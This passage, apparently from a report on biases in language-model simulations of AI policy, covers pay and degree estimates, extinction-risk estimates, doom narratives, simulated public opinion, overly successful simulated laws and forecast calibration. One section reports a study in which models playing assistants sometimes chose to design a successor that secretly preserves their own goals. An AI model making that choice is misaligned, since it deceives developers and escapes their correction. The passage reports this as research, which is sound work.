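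They then showed each model the same job twice, once with its AI title and once with the title of the matched job. The AI title alone raised the models' pay estimates by 10.2%, while the recorded pay for AI jobs was only 2.7% higher. If a job pays $100,000 under the ordinary title, it would pay about $102,700 under the AI title based on the records, and $110,200 based on the models' estimates. The models therefore overestimated pay under the AI title by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073).

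Part of the models' apparent error could come from the reference, which is the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation in an area, and not what the employer offered. Employers commonly take this rate from government tables, which don't distinguish between titles within an occupation. If companies do pay more for the same occupation with "AI" in the title, these records would miss much of the difference.

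The third experiment avoids this problem by having the models estimate counts of the degrees and other credentials a college program awarded in a given year. They overestimated AI programs by 28% more than matched programs in neighboring fields such as cybersecurity and information technology. The gap was about 39% against computer science alone, and it fell to about 15% among programs with figures for the previous year. In a third of the records nobody graduated, so some large relative errors involve very few students. For example, predicting three graduates when there were none counts as a fourfold overestimate on the measure used.

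All 11 models leaned toward AI in both the salary and the degree experiments, although the salary gap ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points. Switching models might reduce the slant but probably wouldn't remove it. The tests ran with the models' reasoning off or at a minimum, and more reasoning might change the estimates.

None of this involved a law or an accident, but a game master makes similar estimates whenever it describes the economy. If the licensing law put 10,000 AI jobs at risk, a game master that overestimates AI employment by 28% would report 12,800, and the simulated unions, mayors and newspapers would all react to the higher number.

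### The predicted risk of catastrophe

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
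| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models are gloomier than the researchers by the median (a signed error of +5 points) but less gloomy by the mean (−6 points), because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities that pull up their mean. These figures therefore don't establish a slant toward doom.

The models' estimates varied much less than the researchers', with a standard deviation of 4.6 points compared with 23.0. Among 20 real researchers, about one would probably put the risk above 70%, and others would put it near zero. Twenty different models would probably give estimates close to 10%. An analyst who used models to simulate an expert hearing would therefore show legislators a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers.

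The models may partly be repeating published polls, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, forecasters, experts or similar sources. Estimates also rose with price, which Kauk uses as a rough proxy for capability, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. Upgrading the model could therefore change a simulation's starting point.

For a narrower kind of harm, models have been slightly more cautious than experts about predicting the worst. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated and real experts' estimates of the factors behind ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the real ones on average and always within 15%. The simulated estimates resembled those of the more conservative human experts, so the total risk may come out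 too low. They also varied less than the real experts' estimates. Breaking a risk into specific questions may leave less room for a dramatic story, but the study didn't test this.

### Do stories about AI end in disaster?

According to the doom-narrative hypothesis, a model given an account of an ordinary AI accident will continue it the way novels and safety warnings about AI usually go. For example, it would continue a newspaper report about a faulty hospital chatbot with a story about machines getting out of control.

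A direct test would give models the openings of AI scenarios, let them continue freely and count how many continuations end in disaster. It would then compare that rate with what people write, or with what followed real incidents. No published study seems to have done this. A forum post, *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories*, proposes a related experiment but reports no results. It would describe the same situation in dramatic or mundane language and ask the model either to write a science fiction story or to predict realistically what will happen. The post would count how often the AI in the scenario misbehaves, but an analyst could count disasters for society instead. With invented results, the table might look like this:

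| Share of continuations that end in disaster | Mundane wording | Dramatic wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Predict what will happen" | 4% | 16% |
| "Write a science fiction story" | 30% | 55% |

The rise from 4% to 30% would show only that the model follows the genre's conventions, since human novelists would write more disasters too. The rise from 4% to 16% would be a problem for a simulation, because the facts are the same and the model has been told to be realistic. Even the 4% could be too high or too low, and we couldn't tell without a reference to compare it with. Many simulations fall somewhere between the two rows. For example, Hogan and Brennen's game master was told to weave the players' plans into a narrative.

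The nearest experiment on training data measured models' own choices as AI assistants, rather than how they simulate society. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each model it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one question, the model could design a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly preserves the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues call the second kind of choice misaligned.

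| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Usual amount plus documents about AIs that misbehave | 51% |
| Usual amount plus documents about AIs that behave well | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Those about misbehaving AIs had a limited effect. The rate stayed at 40% on questions about situations the documents didn't cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on the usual text. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which lasted through post-training.

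These percentages measure how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant, not how it pictures society, because nobody asked the models what a parliament, a company or a frightened crowd would do. They are directly relevant to exercises in which an AI system is a character. They also make the doom-narrative hypothesis somewhat more plausible, because they show that text about AI can change what a model expects an AI to do. Anthropic's explanation of misbehavior in its Claude models also concerns only the models' own behavior. According to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, the company suspects that science fiction is the cause and thinks that extra training on stories about ethical AIs may be the best remedy.

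Research on fiction written by models gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found that stories by GPT-4o-mini were nostalgic and contained little social change, apart from a stock ending in which the village becomes a beacon of hope. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories have fewer loose ends than human ones and that their protagonists more often resolve the plot. Narrators explained the theme outright 77% of the time in AI stories, compared with 52% in human ones.

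Both studies looked at general fiction, and a prompt about a runaway AI may well produce something darker. But a model with these tendencies could also make an AI accident end too neatly, and an analyst who looks only for disasters would miss that slant. The model company's tidy response to the chess robot's accident in the HAIWIRE example may be a case of this.

A separate problem is that AI-written stories can be too similar. Pohl, writing for the University of California, describes a comparison of 250 human and 80 AI stories based on the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with a statue that comes to life. The old myth resembles stories about AI. People wrote varied stories, while the AI tools repeatedly produced nearly the same one. If a game master does this, a hundred simulations of an AI accident may contain only a few different futures.

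Older models also had trouble with dates. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, generated thousands of one-sentence scenarios about Europe. The published examples about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all describe the success of renewable hydrogen, and GPT-3.5 repeated its sentence word for word. The study judged whether scenarios seemed human, not whether they ended well, so these examples aren't evidence of optimism. But the repetition suggests checking that a model's simulation of 2035 differs from its simulation of 2030.

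### Synthetic residents and data centers

Few studies have simulated the public's feelings about AI and compared them with human answers. Peng and colleagues' digital twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the real people did, which suggests a slant toward enthusiasm. A study of data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, had more mixed results.

In *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, Wu, Han and Ren (2025) simulated residents' reactions to a proposed 100-megawatt data center. They created 1,000 personas from census data for each of two counties that already have large data centers. The prompt described the county and the project's expected effects, and each persona answered 13 questions. The human figures below come from a 2025 national poll by Heatmap News about having a data center nearby.

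| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor County, Texas (GPT-5) | 44% | 2% |
| Loudoun County, Virginia (GPT-5) | 10% | 15% |
| US voters (Heatmap poll) | 44% | 42% |

Support in the simulated Taylor County happens to equal the national figure, but opposition almost disappears, partly because 54% of the simulated residents chose "neutral", an option the Heatmap poll didn't offer. For opposition to reach 42%, about three-quarters of those neutral residents would have to be opponents when pressed. Real opinion in Taylor County could also differ a lot from the national average, so Wu and colleagues treat the comparison as qualitative. They describe a way to calibrate the results with a small local survey, but didn't have the money to carry it out.

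They put more weight on the agreement about topics. Both the simulated residents and the real voters worried about water and electricity and valued tax revenue. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the prompt had already told the personas about the project's energy use, environmental impact and economic effects, and the answer options listed many of the same concerns.

The results varied widely by model. For Taylor County, 20% of the residents simulated by GPT-5 expected positive economic effects, compared with 91% of those simulated by Qwen-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba. About 40% of GPT-5's simulated residents and 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's distrusted the government to regulate the project, while almost none of Qwen's did. The personas came from the same census data each time, so differences in the county's population can't explain these gaps. A developer that wanted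 to show local enthusiasm could choose Qwen, and a ministry that wanted to show demand for independent oversight could choose GPT-5.

### What real people think of AI

Checking simulated attitudes for a slant requires current human figures, which depend heavily on the question asked. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from 0 (AI will do more harm) to 100 (more benefit), the average was 56.7.

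Americans seem more negative when a question places AI in a role that people usually fill. *How would Americans react if they learned AI was used* (Yam and Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults about seven situations, such as finding out that AI had made a painting they liked. Reactions to all seven were more negative than positive, though many people said the news wouldn't change their view. The more recent healthcare survey by Yam and colleagues fits this pattern, with twice as many people uncomfortable as comfortable.

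Studies using other methods have found more favorable views of AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected Americans' metaphors for AI and found that they generally described it as warm and competent, although some called it a thief. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which most participants were optimistic about AI and rejected extreme negative statements about it.

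A simulation in which 55% of people feel positive about AI could therefore be too gloomy by one of these measures and far too enthusiastic by another. The analyst has to compare it with a recent survey that asked the same question in the same country. The analyst should also check whether the simulation reproduces the overlap in the British figures. If half of the simulated public is enthusiastic and the other half is worried, the totals may look reasonable, but the simulation leaves out the many people who are both, and whom either side of a campaign over the licensing law might win over.

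Including real survey figures in the prompt may help. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) had models estimate how willing people think others are to support climate action. The models' accuracy depended on whether they were given survey data on how willing people actually were. Nobody has shown this for AI, where opinion is less settled.

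### How one model could have both slants

The same model could give optimistic estimates about AI and write stories in which AI causes catastrophe, because its output depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles. A question about an AI engineer's salary resembles job advertisements and business news, where AI appears alongside growth and high pay. The opening "The system stopped responding to its operators" resembles a thriller. The model can continue both kinds of text well without having a consistent attitude to AI.

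Chinese models may show this kind of inconsistency. In Kauk's study, they gave somewhat higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than American models did. But Qwen's simulated residents were the most optimistic about the data center's economic effects, and both Qwen models in Trabelsi and colleagues' tests overestimated AI salaries more than other salaries. The model versions and prompts differed across these tests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

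A model's estimate of how likely a disaster is also doesn't show how it would describe one unfolding. Kauk's models put the risk at about 10%, but when they had to name the most likely cause if a disaster happened, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI. Another 10% were competition between companies or countries, and almost none were organizational failures or deliberate misuse. Without human answers to this part of the question, we can't tell whether 88% is too high. But a game master that has to write an AI catastrophe may use the same plot nearly every time, even if it gives catastrophe a low probability.

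In the ministry's simulation, inflated estimates of AI's value would exaggerate the law's costs, and catastrophic stories would exaggerate what happens without it. An analyst can check whether the model's estimates and stories conflict without any human data. Before running the simulation, the analyst prompts the model to estimate how often an accident like the one in the scenario leads to deaths. If the estimate is 5%, but people die in 60 of 100 simulated accidents, the stories are far deadlier than the model's own estimate implies. Repeating the test with a medical device in place of the AI system would show whether the gap is specific to AI.

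## Checking whether simulated regulation works too well

A ministry that simulates its licensing law mostly wants to know whether the law would reduce harm. A model may be biased toward predicting that it would. Once told that a rule exists, the model may describe companies complying, the agency enforcing the rule and harm falling. A positive signed error here means the simulation overstates the reduction in harm.

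Several small, generous assumptions can combine into a large error. Suppose a law would halve AI accidents if every company obeyed it from the first day, but it applies for only 70% of the simulated period, companies keep a fifth of their systems outside it, and they obey it for 60% of the rest. The law then achieves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%, of its potential effect. Accidents fall by about 17% instead of 50%, so a simulation that ignored these limits would have a signed error of about +33 percentage points.

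An analyst can read a simulated outcome with six possible omissions in mind:

| Skipped step | What to look for in the simulated outcome |
|---|---|
| Delay | The date on which each duty starts to apply, and whether it is the date in the law |
| Evasion | Companies that relabel, redesign or relocate a product to escape the law |
| Litigation | Who sues, and whether the duty applies while the case is running |
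| Weak enforcement | The agency's staff, the cases it opens and the fines it collects |
| Amendment | Changes to the law after it passes, and who lobbied for them |
| Side effects | People or companies that the law leaves worse off |

One run without a lawsuit or delay proves little, because some real laws take effect on time and nobody sues. But if a hundred runs contain no lawsuit, delay or evasion, the model is probably treating the text of the law as a description of what happens.

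### Rewriting a story under a new law

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write stories about the same future with and without an AI law. They started from 50 harms that generative AI could cause through the news, in 10 groups such as labor, politics and well-being. For each harm, GPT-4 wrote three stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, told it that "the following legislation was enacted", and had it rewrite each story.

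Article 50 is a transparency duty that requires developers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Publishers must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Two of the researchers checked that the stories showed the intended harms, which left 39 harms and 117 pairs of stories. Then 234 people in the United States each read three pairs, so six people rated each pair. Half of the people read the original story first, and the rest read the rewritten one first. They rated each story from 1 to 5 on four questions.

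| Rating | Original story | Average change with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Magnitude (how many people it could affect) | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific the harm is to vulnerable people | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | −0.03 |

The perceived benefit was modest, and only 40% of the stories became less severe. It also depended on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Change in severity |
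|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 |
| Labor | −0.63 |
| Political | −0.56 |
| Well-being | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.36 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | No significant change |

The copyright figure comes from only three pairs of stories. Magnitude fell significantly for labor, media quality and trustworthiness. Specificity to vulnerable people fell for political harms and well-being. Plausibility didn't change significantly for any type. One harm, fatigue with the media, tended to become more severe (+0.22), perhaps because labels give readers one more thing to process.

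These ratings measure how people perceived a story, so they can't show whether Article 50 works. GPT-4 was told that the law existed and made up what followed, and the readers judged that account. If GPT-4 wrote that labels had stopped a false rumor, a careful reader would rate the harm as mild, whatever labels do in real life. Barnett and colleagues present the method as a way to explore ideas before more expensive tests, and say that experts should check whether the described effects are plausible.

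The study also had no control in which GPT-4 rewrote the story with no law or an irrelevant one, so some of the fall in severity may come from the rewriting itself. A ministry that copies the method could add a third version of each story, rewritten under an irrelevant law such as one about parking permits.

Some of the stories skip steps on the checklist. In one original, an AI news generator invents a scandal that forces a candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the false article has an "AI-generated" tag, and every reader pays attention to a human fact-check. Someone trying to destroy a candidate would have good reason to leave the tag off, and many readers would miss the correction. The fall in severity for labor harms raises a similar doubt, since Article 50 doesn't stop a publisher from replacing its journalists with AI.

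A pair of scenarios in the appendix of *Simulating Policy Impacts* shows a different error. An AI system reports a booming job market while the main character's brother can't find work. In the scenario set after the law takes effect, the article is labeled, and she trusts it because she believes labeled articles have undergone human review. That is nearly the opposite of the rule, since Article 50 exempts reviewed text from the disclosure duty. But the news is still false in this scenario, so GPT-4 didn't assume that obeying the law would remove the harm.

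The prompts may have made GPT-4's stories less optimistic, because they included the instruction "DO NOT introduce any possible resolutions to the harms". This was meant to avoid influencing the readers, but a simulation without that instruction might portray laws as more successful. Readers found the stories almost equally plausible with and without the law, so a general question about plausibility is unlikely to reveal that a story lacks a lawsuit or a regulator.

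### Searching for the best package of laws

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this process on a larger scale. It looked for combinations of measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensational news. Members of the public had suggested the measures in earlier work. The 31 measures against manipulation alone allow 2³¹, or about two billion, packages.

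A genetic algorithm searched these packages. It starts with random ones, scores them, combines parts of the best, makes a few random changes, and repeats the process until the scores stop improving. The score is

*F* = *αM* − *βC* + *γD*

where *M* is the perceived reduction in harm, *C* is the cost according to the researchers, and *D* is the public's support for the measures. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* let a policymaker decide how much each part matters.

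To calculate *M*, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote three stories under each package and then rated them as a panel of five imaginary judges. On a test set of 18 stories, its ratings correlated with those of 109 people at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations show that the model can imitate readers' reactions to a story, but they don't test whether the story is right about the law. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction.

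With equal weights, the best packages usually contained a single measure and reduced severity by 1.28 points. When only harm counted, they contained 11 measures on average and reduced severity by 1.76 points. One measure therefore achieved almost three-quarters of the reduction that 11 did. Perhaps the best measures are very effective, but o3-mini may also soften a story whenever it adds a law. GPT-4 wrote the original stories and o3-mini the new versions, so a difference in writing style could also contribute. Two Claude models rated the changes about the same as o3-mini did, which makes it less likely that o3-mini's ratings were biased toward its own writing.

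These reductions are much larger than the 0.38 in the 2024 study, but the two aren't comparable. The algorithm kept whichever packages scored best, so some of them probably scored well partly by chance, whereas the 0.38 is an average over all the stories for one law.

The clearest sign of a skipped step is that, when the researchers left cost out of the score, the winning package in 67% of runs included at least one measure that an expert on the team considered legally or technically impossible. One such measure would have made it illegal to misrepresent facts using AI. The prompt described the measures as "enacted via legislation", which gave o3-mini little reason to account for the chance that a court would strike them down.

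In the two rewritten stories the paper prints in full, companies mostly obey and nobody sues, but the benefits are limited. A false article about drinking pesticide gets past mandatory fact-checking, and a journalist who lost her job to AI doesn't get it back, although the newspaper now has more human writing. An analyst should score compliance and harm separately, because a model can be too optimistic about one and realistic about the other.

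### Do models lean toward regulation?

A model that expects government action to succeed would probably make simulated AI laws succeed too. The closest evidence comes from economics. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, collected 878 published findings on questions where pro-government and pro-market thinking predict different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. They asked 20 models to predict the direction of each effect. The models correctly predicted 70.3% of the findings that fit pro-government expectations and 59.8% of those that fit pro-market ones. Of the 20 models, 17 were more accurate on the pro-government findings.

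A gap like this can arise without any overall slant. Of the 878 findings, 57.7% fit the pro-government view. A model that guessed at random, choosing "pro-government" 57.7% of the time, would be right about 57.7% of those findings and 42.3% of the rest. That is a gap of about 15 points, even though the model's share of pro-government answers would match the share in the findings. When the real models chose one of the two sides, they chose the pro-government one 59.5% of the time, about 2 points too often.

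The gap also varied by subject, from 20 points in healthcare to 1 point in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate on pro-market findings. A ministry therefore can't assume that its model is biased toward regulation. The data-center study also found that simulated residents' trust in government differed by model.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) is less relevant here than its name suggests. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models to estimate the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the corresponding bad outcome in 60 invented situations, 10 of them about policy. A model's score is its estimate for the good outcome minus the probability implied by its estimate for the bad one, or *P*(good) − (100 − *P*(bad)). Cho and Koshiyama classify positive scores as optimistic, and 14 of the 16 models had positive scores.

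But this score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. If a model gives a law a 70% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure, it scores 70 − 55 = +15. If it reverses the two numbers, it scores 45 − 30 = +15 again. A positive score only shows that the two answers add up to more than 100%, so the model overrates whichever outcome the question names. An analyst who asks "How likely is the law to work?" should therefore also ask how likely it is to fail.

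The same study found that one extra sentence can matter more than this inconsistency. Adding a favorable sentence instead of an unfavorable one made a difference of about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Describing the regulator in the briefing as "experienced" or "newly created" could have a similar effect on a simulated law.

### Comparing predicted effects with measured ones

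Models can predict the effects of many economic programs well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans for studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The full sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers. On the most recent 862 questions, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. The line relating forecasts to results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal, so these forecasts didn't exaggerate effects twofold as GPT-4's did in survey experiments.

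This is good evidence that current models don't always expect interventions to work far too well, but it is weaker evidence about laws. Almost all of the studies were randomized trials, in which researchers arrange for the treatment to reach people, whereas a law may be late, unenforced or tied up in court. Only two of the 39 papers initially selected examined actual rules, one on phone bans in schools and one on buying sugary drinks with food assistance. Vivalt's main measures also leave out the sign of the error, so they don't show whether the predictions erred toward success.

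*No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses a design that would suit AI laws better. It covers five policy changes related to crowdsourced fact-checking on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers use earlier data to estimate what activity would have been without each change. They compare this with actual activity in days 1 to 14 and days 29 to 90, and count a difference of up to 20% as "stable". Models and 12 people familiar with the system answer the same 40 questions from the same material.

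The correct answer is "stable" for 13 of the 40, so a model that always predicts change would get about a third of them wrong. The later period can also show whether an early effect fades. But five policy changes is a small sample, and an AI law would need to be followed for longer because companies may take years to adapt or go to court.

Models may be especially likely to overestimate how well a measure works when they wrote it themselves. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that models' edits made news articles more acceptable to readers from the other party, but that the models overestimated how well the edits worked. A ministry that has a model draft a law and then simulate its effects should use a different model for each task, or at least test whether the model that drafted the law rates it more highly than other models do.

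Simulations of persuasion often overestimate its effects, but an analyst can't correct the simulated effects of a law by halving them all. Li and Ji found that the errors varied with the intervention, the outcome and the prompt, and that some predicted effects had the wrong sign.

None of these studies compared the simulated effect of an AI law on harm with its measured effect. It is plausible that models make AI regulation work too well, and the stories contain examples of this, but the typical size of the bias is unknown.

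### When the story needs the law to fail

Simulated regulation could also fail too often, because failures give the game master more to write about. If a licensing law prevents an accident, there is little to narrate, but a failed inspection, a corrupt official or a company that hides its best model provides a plot for the next turn. An instruction to "Include unexpected consequences", like the one in the Azuristan game, would strengthen this bias.

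Both slants could occur in the same simulation. A model playing a company may comply because post-training made it cooperative, while the game master invents a disaster that the law fails to stop. The ministry would then see the law fail despite compliance, when the real problem might be that companies break an otherwise effective law. To check whether the story format contributes to these failures, the analyst can request the outcome of the same scenario once as a story and once as an auditor's dry annual report, and compare how often the law fails in each.

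### People make the same assumptions

Human policy writers also forget that others will resist their plans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for managing very powerful AI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. One common fault is that an important actor ignores its incentives for no apparent reason. For example, someone drafting an international agreement on AI safety may forget that the countries that sign it will probably look for ways out.

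The group recommends writing the story in detail and repeatedly asking "what happens next?" It also suggests asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what serves it best, given what the others are doing. When the group applied the method to its own plan, it found that the United States and China agreed in the story to pause AI development before the technology to verify a pause existed, so it added a crash program for verification earlier in the story.

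These examples come from people who favor the method, so they don't show how often human plans are too optimistic. They do suggest that experts' predictions are unreliable for detecting this slant, since a model and a panel of experts could both leave out the lawsuits and so agree. Models also learn from policy proposals, whose authors usually want to show that the policy would work.

The equilibrium question can also make a simulation too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that real actors don't always pursue their interests well, and a commenter on the article gave tariffs as an example of policy driven by ego. Companies also obey some laws that they could profitably break, out of habit or fear for their reputation. If the ministry instructs every simulated company to exploit every loophole, the result may be as unrealistic as the optimistic simulation. The AI Futures Project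 also warns that a detailed story can make its author too confident that it will happen.

### A deadline that moved

The EU AI Act shows how much one skipped step can matter. Its duties for high-risk AI systems were to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the first group to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline. It also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, so amending a law doesn't always weaken it.

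Suppose an analyst in 2024 simulated the effects of the hiring rules until the end of 2028, and that the rules would prevent 100 unfair rejections a month once they applied. They would apply for 29 months and prevent 2,900 rejections under the original date, compared with 13 months and 1,300 rejections under the new one. The simulation would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.2, even if every company complied perfectly. If it ended in November 2027, it would show 16 months of benefits from duties that had not yet started.

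Nobody in 2024 could have been sure of the postponement, so a single run that missed it would not show bias. A better check is to give the model only the law and its timetable, run the simulation a hundred times, and count the runs in which any deadline moves. If no deadline moves in any run, the analyst should add a delay to some of the runs by hand and see whether the law still looks worth passing.

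## Checking the probabilities a model gives

The ministry can get a probability from a language model in two ways. It can ask directly how likely the licensing law is to pass by the end of June, or it can run its simulation 100 times and count the runs in which the law passes. AI systems that answer directly are now about as accurate as expert human forecasters on many real questions. That record is weaker evidence that counts from simulated stories are accurate, and weaker still that forecasts of the law's effects are accurate.

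### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single outcome isn't enough to judge a probability. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and it fails, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because the test is whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

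Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ(*f* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a model makes 20 forecasts about the months after the law is announced:

| Events | Forecast | Number of events | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, such as a minister resigning | 40% | 10 | 1 |
| Routine, such as a committee meeting on schedule | 70% | 10 | 7 |

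The dramatic event that happened adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the total, and each of the nine that didn't adds 0.4² = 0.16, so the ten dramatic events add 1.80. The routine events, calculated the same way, add 2.10, so the Brier score is 3.90/20 = 0.195.

That figure has three parts, which Allan Murphy separated in 1973 in a paper on weather forecasting:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

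Base uncertainty depends only on the events. Eight of the 20 happened, or 40%, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the score a forecaster would get by answering 40% every time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. The two groups happened 10% and 70% of the time, each 30 points from the overall 40%, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error is the squared gap between forecast and frequency in each group, averaged across the groups. The gap gives 0.3² = 0.09 for the dramatic events and zero for the routine ones, so the average is 0.045. The total is 0.045 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.195.

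This model separates the two kinds of event well but gives the dramatic ones too high a probability. Lowering that probability from 40% to 10% would improve its score to 0.15. A model with no resolution would be much harder to correct, because its probabilities don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones.

The Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low. A second model that gave the dramatic events 10% and the routine ones 40% would also score 0.195. The first model's forecasts average 55% and the second's average 25%, while 40% of the events happened, so their signed errors are +15 and −15 points. An analyst should therefore also report the signed error, separately for dramatic and routine events. But ten events per group are too few to prove a slant. Even if each dramatic event had an independent 40% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance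 that at most one of the ten happened.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five favorites wins instead of one in ten, but gives the more useful forecast. In this example, the second forecaster also gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

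The Brier score gives little weight to skill at predicting rare events. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, half of the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is fairly good at the coin flips scores about 0.10, which is better. A ministry that mainly fears a catastrophic accident could therefore choose the wrong model by comparing average scores.

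### How accurate AI forecasters are now

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reports that the best models at the time were roughly as accurate as the median of an ordinary public survey, and clearly worse than superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Models have improved a great deal since. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems already held five of the top ten places on August 20, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though de Neufville works with a company that builds such a system.

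Metaculus, the forecasting platform behind the cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 this spring. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot this summer. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points.

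The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems, the best of them from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark with its own questions. However, superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable every year.

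The half of ForecastBench that uses prediction-market questions, where the AI systems see the current market price, is also disputed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard scored worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for luck across so many comparisons. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objection matters for AI policy because a ministry's question about its own draft law usually has no market price to copy.

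The Metaculus comparison is less open to this objection because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its spring tournament, and the bots still came close to matching the professionals. But the questions had to resolve within a few months. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Some were about AI and law, but Metaculus broke down its comparison by question type, not subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's July results don't separate AI policy either, so a ministry can't look up how accurate these systems are in that field.

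Forecasts of AI progress may be an exception to the good record. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. This summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026, and AI then did. One such miss is weak evidence, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander also notes that some experts deny there is a problem. If forecasters do consistently underestimate progress, a simulation that relies on their forecasts would show powerful systems arriving too late, and the licensing law would seem less urgent than it is.

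### Which way the errors point

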